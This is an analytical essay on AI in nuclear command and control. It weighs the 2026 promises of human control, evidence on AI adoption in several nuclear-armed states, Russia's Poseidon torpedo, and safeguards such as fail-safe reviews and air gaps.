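The NPT has not produced a common rule either. The American and Russian reports of 2026 were national statements, and the conference they were written for ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

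### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had a chance to go further when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The short declaration they issued, published by China's state news agency, contains nothing about AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command, but the leaders did not commit to discussing it.

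They also set no date for the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Kimball called the sentence about nuclear war "positive" but wanted action on disarmament.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers repeated the statement on 3 January 2022. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Russia has kept to the literal meaning of the statement, since it has not fought a nuclear war, but the other leaders presumably hoped that it would also discourage nuclear threats. A state could likewise keep to the literal meaning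 of a promise of human control by leaving a person at the launch console, while ignoring everything else the promise was supposed to protect.

A separate claim about AI came from a meeting between Trump and Xi on the same day. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions" made by "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

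These versions differ on which decisions the agreement covers. If it covers any military decision, it might restrict software that selects individual targets. If it covers only major operations, a state could let AI run much of the fighting after a person had started it. None of the versions mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear attack would surely count as a major military action. Bessent's "involved" is weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, since someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

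China's account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and reports no agreement on military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but this diplomatic phrase refers to relations in general, including trade, rather than nuclear deterrence specifically.

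Trump and Xi may well have reached the understanding that Bessent described. The Korea Times reports that Trump said they agreed that AI guardrails were good, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI. But a cabinet member's description of a conversation is weaker than the 2024 statement, which both governments affirmed in the same words.

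### What the promises are worth as evidence

A promise of human control is informative only if a careful government is more likely to make it than a careless one. Suppose 90% of careful governments would make the promise, and 70% of careless ones would too, to look responsible. Someone who thought a government was 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate only to about 56% after hearing the promise. These percentages are invented, but the real difference between the two groups is probably small, because the promise is easy to make and outsiders can't check the software.

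The American promise is worth somewhat more than this, because it survived a change of president. The Trump administration was willing to abandon or review nuclear positions it inherited. In 2025, for instance, it voted against a resolution supporting the nuclear test-ban treaty because several paragraphs conflicted with its policy or were under review. Yet in 2026 it repeated the promise of human control and kept the parts about informing the president and ending nuclear use. Neither party seems to have wanted the freedom to break the promise, though both may simply regard it as harmless.

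Horowitz expected insecure states to be less willing to commit to human control of launch. North Korea fits this prediction, but Pakistan doesn't, since it has endorsed one of the broadest texts despite facing a stronger conventional rival. Russia is in between, with a promise too vague to rule out the systems it is most likely to want.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have very different forces and enemies, yet each has publicly favoured human control. India repeated that humans would decide even as it refused to support the Assembly's resolution. This is good evidence that governments think openly supporting letting machines launch nuclear weapons would look irresponsible. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do with warning software or uncrewed submarines, on which there is no comparable agreement.

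### Whether a promise would hold in a crisis

Breaking a promise can be costly. A government that announced an automatic launch system after promising human control might lose the trust of allies, provoke its rivals and face opposition at home. We can add this cost to the earlier inequality for a state deciding whether to automate retaliation. It now adopts the system if

a × d × V > f × C + r × B

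where r is the yearly chance that others discover the broken promise, and B is the cost to the government if they do. As before, the left side is the expected benefit of more reliable retaliation, with V the value of retaliating, and f × C is the expected harm from a false launch.

In the earlier example, the insecure state gained 0.4% of V a year from the system and lost 0.1% through the risk of a false launch, for a net gain of 0.3%. If r is 10%, the promise changes the state's decision only if B is at least 3% of V. Even that would be an enormous political penalty, because V in this example equals C, the harm from an accidental nuclear launch. If a crisis raised the chance of attack from 1% to 10%, B would have to be at least 39% of V.

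The secure state's expected gain and loss from automation in the same crisis, by contrast, were equal, at 0.1% of V each, so even a small further loss from breaking its promise would make automation the worse choice. Promises are therefore likely to restrain a nearly indifferent state but to do little to restrain a desperate one.

Secrecy weakens them further by lowering r. A state that built a hidden dead hand, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, might never have to explain itself. But a state that wanted to use automation for blackmail would have to let its enemy know about the system for the threat to work. It would then almost certainly suffer politically, though a leader might accept that to show that the threat was serious.

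The inequality may understate what promises can do, because it represents automation as a single decision by a leader. A state has to design, pay for and test an automatic launch system long before it can use one. A promise gives officials a reason to reject the project at that stage, when the danger of attack seems remote. If the system doesn't exist when a crisis comes, leaders under pressure can't break the promise by using it. Section 1638 may be especially useful here, because members of Congress can cite it when the Pentagon requests money for such a system.

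This works best for a system that officials would recognise as a breach. An engineer given a contract for an automatic launch trigger would know that it conflicted with American policy, but one asked to build software that sorts warning data would have no reason to think so, even though the promise covers informing the president. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements need to turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. For warning software, this could mean specifying which raw data an officer must see and who must be told when AI helped write a report. Governments could adopt such rules for their own forces without a treaty, which would give officials specific requirements to check contracts against.

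## What is known about AI in today's nuclear forces

The strong claim is that nuclear-armed states will adopt autonomy in their nuclear forces only where it increases stability. If their present choices fit that claim, we should see AI in jobs such as maintenance and secure communications, and much less of it in warning, advice to leaders and uncrewed nuclear weapons.

The public evidence varies in strength. Armed forces already use some systems, and governments have funded or tested others. Officials have described systems they want, and analysts have speculated about many more. A claim that AI may guide a particular missile is still speculation when it appears in a list of real weapons.

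Two surveys together cover every nuclear-armed state except Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), written for SIPRI, collects official, technical and media reports on those three countries. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) examines the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises and draws partly on confidential discussions among their experts.

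Whether nuclear command already contains AI also depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that more than 60 specialists who met in Washington in February 2026 regarded AI as already present in parts of nuclear command. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. Both could be right if they mean different things by AI. Saltini, for example, counts rule-based software as AI, and nuclear command has contained some since the Cold War. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that AI is "already in" nuclear command unless they are told which software is meant and what it does.

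### The United States

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear forces than any other country. It expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade on operating and modernising them, and new command systems are a major part of the work. That total doesn't show how much will be spent on AI.

The clearest official statement on AI is in General Cotton's testimony to the Senate in March 2025. He said that US Strategic Command needed data scientists with AI expertise, and that new digital engineering tools might help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). He was describing adoption as an aim, so machine learning probably had only a small place in the core of the system at the time.

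His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised nuclear command, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. But he also listed new conventional weapons, so he may not have meant that the AI was going into nuclear command itself.

Firmer evidence comes from the laboratories that maintain American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the stockpile, published an AI strategy in March 2024. The agency wants to use AI to design components faster, compare test results with simulations, help certify parts and monitor ageing weapons. Saalman adds that the national laboratories use OpenAI's models. Like predictive maintenance, these uses are consistent with the strong claim but provide little evidence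 for it.

The United States has also tested aircraft that AI can fly, including the X-62 VISTA and the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie. Saalman includes them because such aircraft could accompany and support nuclear-capable ones. A bomber's crew might come to depend on these escorts during a nuclear mission, though using them would not put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed aircraft.

Most of the pressure to adopt AI comes from outside the nuclear forces. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four trials of generative AI across 15 kinds of task, including command and control and decision support. In January 2026 it adopted an "AI-first" strategy that describes adoption as a race. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting, one panellist argued that slowness can help in a nuclear crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. Even if the Pentagon keeps its promise of human control over nuclear weapons,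 the rest of the military could teach its staff to value speed.

American policy calls for human "control" of nuclear decisions but only appropriate human "judgment" over the use of force by conventional weapons. Saalman thinks this difference could complicate rules for systems with both nuclear and conventional roles. A bomber might use the same route-planning software for either kind of mission, and engineers would probably build it to the looser standard.

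A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors might expose American missile submarines, and it suggested exploring land-based missiles that could move by road. Such missiles would be harder to hit, and they are a much safer remedy than an automatic trigger. This is only one paper, but it shows that fear for a deterrent can lead to proposals other than risky automation.

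### China

In its November 2025 white paper, China lists strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities it wants for its nuclear forces. A report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, suggests that a launch order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. This short chain would be quick, but few people in it could question an order based on a false warning.

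The best evidence on China concerns research and contracts, and most of it isn't specifically nuclear. In 2015 a state missile manufacturer, CASIC, began working on deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. In 2020 the military reportedly bought an AI platform that warns of cyberattacks, and one unit has ordered software that processes text in several languages. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons. Any of these could eventually influence a nuclear decision, but there is no public proof that they do.

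Claims about AI inside Chinese missiles are weaker. Saalman's summary lists the DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, among systems with AI-related functions, but in her detailed account she writes that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She also writes that two Chinese bombers "may" have some automated decision aids. China's submarine-launched missiles don't come up in the AI discussions she surveyed.

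Chinese scholars have made several of the same arguments as Western analysts. In 2018 two researchers at Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could reassure rivals. They also worried that the United States would learn to track mobile missiles, and that the resulting arms race might force countries to deploy unsafe AI. But they noted that a threatened state could protect itself in other ways, such as hardening its silos, deceiving the enemy or attacking the enemy's sensors. These arguments are not evidence of what the Chinese military has decided.

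### India, Pakistan and the European powers

India's official reports contain almost nothing about AI in its nuclear forces. A 2022 defence ministry report covers military AI from surveillance to logistics, but the word "nuclear" does not appear in it. Saalman adds that Indian diplomats have refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear forces with her. She finds signs of two uses of AI, both well away from the launch decision. One is in manufacturing India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, and the other is in a system for managing the equipment aboard its next generation of warships, including nuclear vessels.

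Britain and France have made AI central to their defence strategies, but Saltini found little public information on AI in the nuclear forces of any recognised nuclear power except the United States. There is also little public information on AI in Russia's command system, including whatever remains of Perimeter. For Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, any confident account of AI in nuclear command would be guesswork.

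Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear powers see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. This counts a little against the strong claim, because decision support is among the uses that worry specialists most. But seeing value in AI is far from adopting it, and her evidence came largely from experts outside government.

The table sorts the main cases by how far each has got and how much it tells us about the strong claim.

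| Country and use | How far it has got | Bearing on the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States: AI for warhead design and upkeep | Funded, with some tools in use | Weak support, since almost any government would want it |
| United States: AI-flown aircraft that could escort bombers | Tested | Unclear, since they carry no nuclear weapons |
| United States: machine learning in nuclear command | Stated aim | Depends on the task it performs |
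| China: AI for radar data and cyber warning | Researched or funded | Unclear, since no nuclear role is public |
| China: AI guidance for the DF-26 | Speculation | None |
| India: AI in missile production | Reported in use | Weak support |
| Britain and France: AI for warning and advice | Expert interest, with no known system | Very little |
| Russia: Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon | Tested, according to Russia | The most serious challenge |

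### A bomber with a crew and a torpedo without one

American and Russian choices about uncrewed nuclear delivery can be compared because both governments have discussed the weapons in public. The US Air Force planned to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, said he wanted a person in the loop, particularly because the aircraft would have a nuclear mission. Russia chose to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

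Rand's choice of a crewed bomber looks like restraint, but the trust gap would have led to the same decision. The Air Force was willing to give up a bomber that could stay in the air longer and would put no pilots at risk. A crew can also notice that something is wrong and turn back. However, air forces are largely run by pilots, who may prefer crewed aircraft for reasons that have little to do with nuclear stability.

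The contrast with Russia is also less sharp than it first appears. The United States already has hundreds of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, all of them uncrewed. Like them, Russia's Poseidon is a one-way weapon, so it is more like a missile than a bomber. It differs from a missile mainly in how long it could operate with no one aboard.

El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives Poseidon a range of up to 10,000 km and a possible speed of 100 knots, while Russian estimates put its speed at 60 to 70 knots. At these speeds, travelling the full range would take two to four days. A ballistic missile would cover that distance in about half an hour, so a war could begin and end before a Poseidon reached a city.

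### Where Poseidon stands

Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018. On 29 October 2025 he said that Russia had tested it the day before, launching it from a submarine and running it on nuclear power for the first time. He did not say where the test took place or give other details, according to the Associated Press (2025). Public knowledge of what the test achieved therefore comes mainly from his statement.

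Three days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine it has built specifically to carry Poseidon. The defence ministry mentioned only "robotic systems of various types" (Janes, *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*). In August 2026 the submarine left port and began trials in the White Sea (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). According to unconfirmed reports, it has six launch tubes.

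Poseidon was still in testing in late October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The experts it quotes thought the tests were probably being run from an older research submarine, the Belgorod. They expected the navy to receive the submarine Khabarovsk within a year or two and guessed that the first Poseidons would go on duty before 2030. There is no good evidence that Russia has the weapon ready for use.

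Outsiders know even less about Poseidon's autonomy. It is described as "autonomous" and "robotic", which means it has no crew and must steer itself for much of its journey. But it may not need machine learning for this, since rule-based software can steer a torpedo along a planned route. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, told Izvestia that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until a signal started its mission, so by his account a person still begins the attack.

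It is unclear whether a person could stop a Poseidon as well as start it. Under water, a weapon that can receive a brief signal to start may not be able to report its position or confirm a change of orders. Nobody outside Russia knows what Poseidon would do if a signal arrived damaged, or if it met a ship its designers hadn't anticipated. These questions matter more for Poseidon than for a missile because more could change during its journey.

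### Why Russia might want it

One explanation is that Russia fears it could not retaliate after an attack. William Alberque, a former arms control official for NATO and the United States, thinks Poseidon could stay at sea for long periods as a second-strike weapon, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of reporting in The Telegraph. The analysts in Izvestia expect Russia to build more submarines like the Khabarovsk so that at least one is always on duty, which would make sense for a retaliatory force.

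Another explanation is missile defence. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet and so not a neutral source on Russian weapons, describes Poseidon as a way to bypass it. Interceptors that can hit warheads in space can't stop a torpedo. This is a more specific version of the first explanation, since missile defences worry Russia mainly because they might stop any missiles that survived an attack.

The specific version is more convincing. If Russia's main fear were decapitation, a Poseidon that waits for a signal would be little help, because somebody would still have to be alive to send it. Poseidon makes more sense for a government that expects its orders to reach its forces but isn't sure its missiles will get past enemy defenses.

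Poseidon may also be intended to frighten people. The Barents Observer's *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone* emphasises the test's psychological effect when Moscow wanted to display its deterrent. Russia announced the test a week after saying it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 15 hours. A presenter on Russian state television has since called on Putin to use Poseidon against Britain. Russia would need only a handful to make threats, and Richard Connolly, a specialist in Russian defence policy, told The Telegraph that Poseidon is a niche weapon for extreme situations and that Russia isn't producing it in large numbers.

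The idea is also much older than these worries about AI or modern missile defences. Soviet planners considered a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. Part of the explanation may be that Russian designers had long wanted to build one and finally got the money.

In future, regular patrols, several carrier submarines and investment in communicating with submerged weapons would suggest that Russia wants Poseidon for retaliation, while a single submarine and occasional announcements would suggest that it wants Poseidon for signalling. The current evidence fits both motives, and Putin may well have both.

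Poseidon is the hardest case for the strong claim, but a defender of the claim can answer that it is too slow for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles. Even from 100 km offshore, it would need almost an hour to reach the coast at 60 knots, while a missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. A Russian government that felt sure it could retaliate might also have less reason to fire early in a crisis.

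This answer covers only Russia's fears. Other countries would face nuclear weapons waiting somewhere in the ocean, and their navies would try hard to find them. A collision, a reactor fault or an attempt to destroy one could begin a crisis in which neither side knew exactly what had happened. If the weapons are meant mainly to frighten Europeans, Russia has accepted these dangers for political advantage, and the strong claim is false at least in this case.

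### Why outsiders can't settle the matter by watching

A submarine of about 10,000 tons is hard to hide. Russian military bloggers reported that the Khabarovsk had gone to sea, and a photograph of it in the White Sea on 17 August 2026 appeared on social media. The Insider published the photograph and the bloggers' reports in *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea*.

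A state can easily hide a software update. If Russia gave its warning computers a new machine-learning system, the buildings, antennas and satellites could look exactly as they do now. Outsiders can estimate that Poseidon is about 20 metres long and 2 metres across, but they can't tell from its shape whether its software keeps it on a fixed route or makes more complicated choices.

A government's silence about AI in its warning system is therefore poor evidence of restraint. It may have rejected AI, may be testing it secretly or may never have considered it, and observers abroad could not tell which.

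Saalman's survey lists many more AI projects connected to nuclear forces for the United States than for India, but the United States also publishes many more documents, so a count of the projects reflects openness as well as adoption. Much of the public information on China and India comes from technical and industry reports, and companies have a reason to describe ordinary software as AI when they are trying to sell it.

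Inspections would help less than they did with missiles. Inspectors can recount missiles, and a country needs time to build more, but engineers could replace a warning computer's software hours after an inspector examined it. To prove that no AI influenced its warnings, a state would also have to open up every other system that supplies information to its officers. No military would agree to that, because it would show an enemy where to attack.

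### What fail-safe reviews could find

A government can at least find out what AI is in its own forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, recommends that every nuclear-armed state regularly conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent examinations of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use.

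Such a review could be very useful against the gradual loss of human control. Reviewers with full access could start with the leader's briefing and work backwards, listing each tool that had shaped it. They might discover that three seemingly separate reports came from the same language model. They could also plant an error in an exercise to see who caught it, or switch off a tool to see whether staff could still do the job.

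The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing how people perform with AI in nuclear-related systems, as well as how the AI performs alone. It also warns of function creep, in which people gradually use a tool for more sensitive work than its original purpose. For example, a program that predicts when missile parts will fail might begin to estimate how many missiles are ready, and those estimates might then influence a president's options. Each step would look minor, but a review could catch a change that was not caught when the program was first approved.

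The first difficulty is finding qualified reviewers. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Reviewers would need both kinds of knowledge and very high security clearances, and few people have all three.

Software would also change faster than anyone could review it. If a system were reviewed every five years and updated every month, about 60 versions would come into use between reviews. Governments could require a new test after each important update, but somebody would have to decide which updates were important.

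A review can't do much about deliberate choices. Even if Russian reviewers concluded that nobody could launch a Poseidon by accident, NATO would still have good reason to dislike the weapon. The detailed findings would probably stay secret, so a review might make a country safer without doing much to reassure its rivals. Governments that are already careful also seem the most likely to order a review.

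### What experts could learn from each other

Technical exchanges could give rivals some of the reassurance that secret reviews can't provide. Saltini recommends that officials discuss how to keep human control while experts outside government work on practical ways to ensure it. Her project brought together specialists from all five recognised nuclear powers for exercises in which they believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using tools with AI. Such exercises are worthwhile because that belief could cause trouble even if it were wrong.

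Participants in talks could agree on what they mean by human control, describe faults that any country's software might have, and explain how they would report an incident, all without revealing how a particular warning system works. Saalman suggests organising talks around AI's functions, because comparable information on these is available for China, India and the United States even where official policies are vague. Discussing AI for maintenance or launch detection might make more progress than another argument over the word "control".

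Exchanges depend on people being willing to talk and tell the truth. India's diplomats have been unwilling to discuss the subject, at least with Saalman. A government could also send experts who honestly describe a cautious programme because they haven't been told about a riskier one.

Saltini also proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into nuclear command. States could score each model's risks to decide which ones to exclude. The scoring could help a government that wanted to restrain itself, but its rivals would have no good way to check whether it had.

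### Keeping AI away from launch systems

A state can also physically separate its launch systems from networks that use AI. This separation, called an air gap, prevents a faulty AI agent on an ordinary military network, or a hacker who takes control of the agent, from sending a launch order. It is one of the strongest protections available because it doesn't depend on the AI being reliable or on a tired officer noticing a mistake.

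The Federation of American Scientists also discusses air-gapped AI, models that run on isolated military computers. This different arrangement protects against less, because isolation would make an outside attack harder, but the AI would still be inside the sensitive system and could give bad advice. The company that built it might also find it harder to see how officers were using it or to correct faults.

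Some participants in a February 2026 meeting wanted AI companies to refuse to let their systems have launch authority. A company can enforce such a rule more easily if it controls access to its model, but it may come under pressure to drop the rule. That same month, the Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the company's AI safeguards.

Modernisation may make it harder to keep nuclear command systems separate from outside networks. The United States has considered using commercial systems in its future nuclear command network, and these often rely on frequent updates and outside connections. A rival would also have trouble confirming an air gap, because satellite images can't show that a cable is missing.

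Isolation works best for launch computers, which need to accept very few messages and can reject all others. Warning and advice are much harder to isolate because officers need information from the outside world. An air gap can't keep out a mistaken report that an analyst wrote with AI and a colleague carried into the briefing room on paper.
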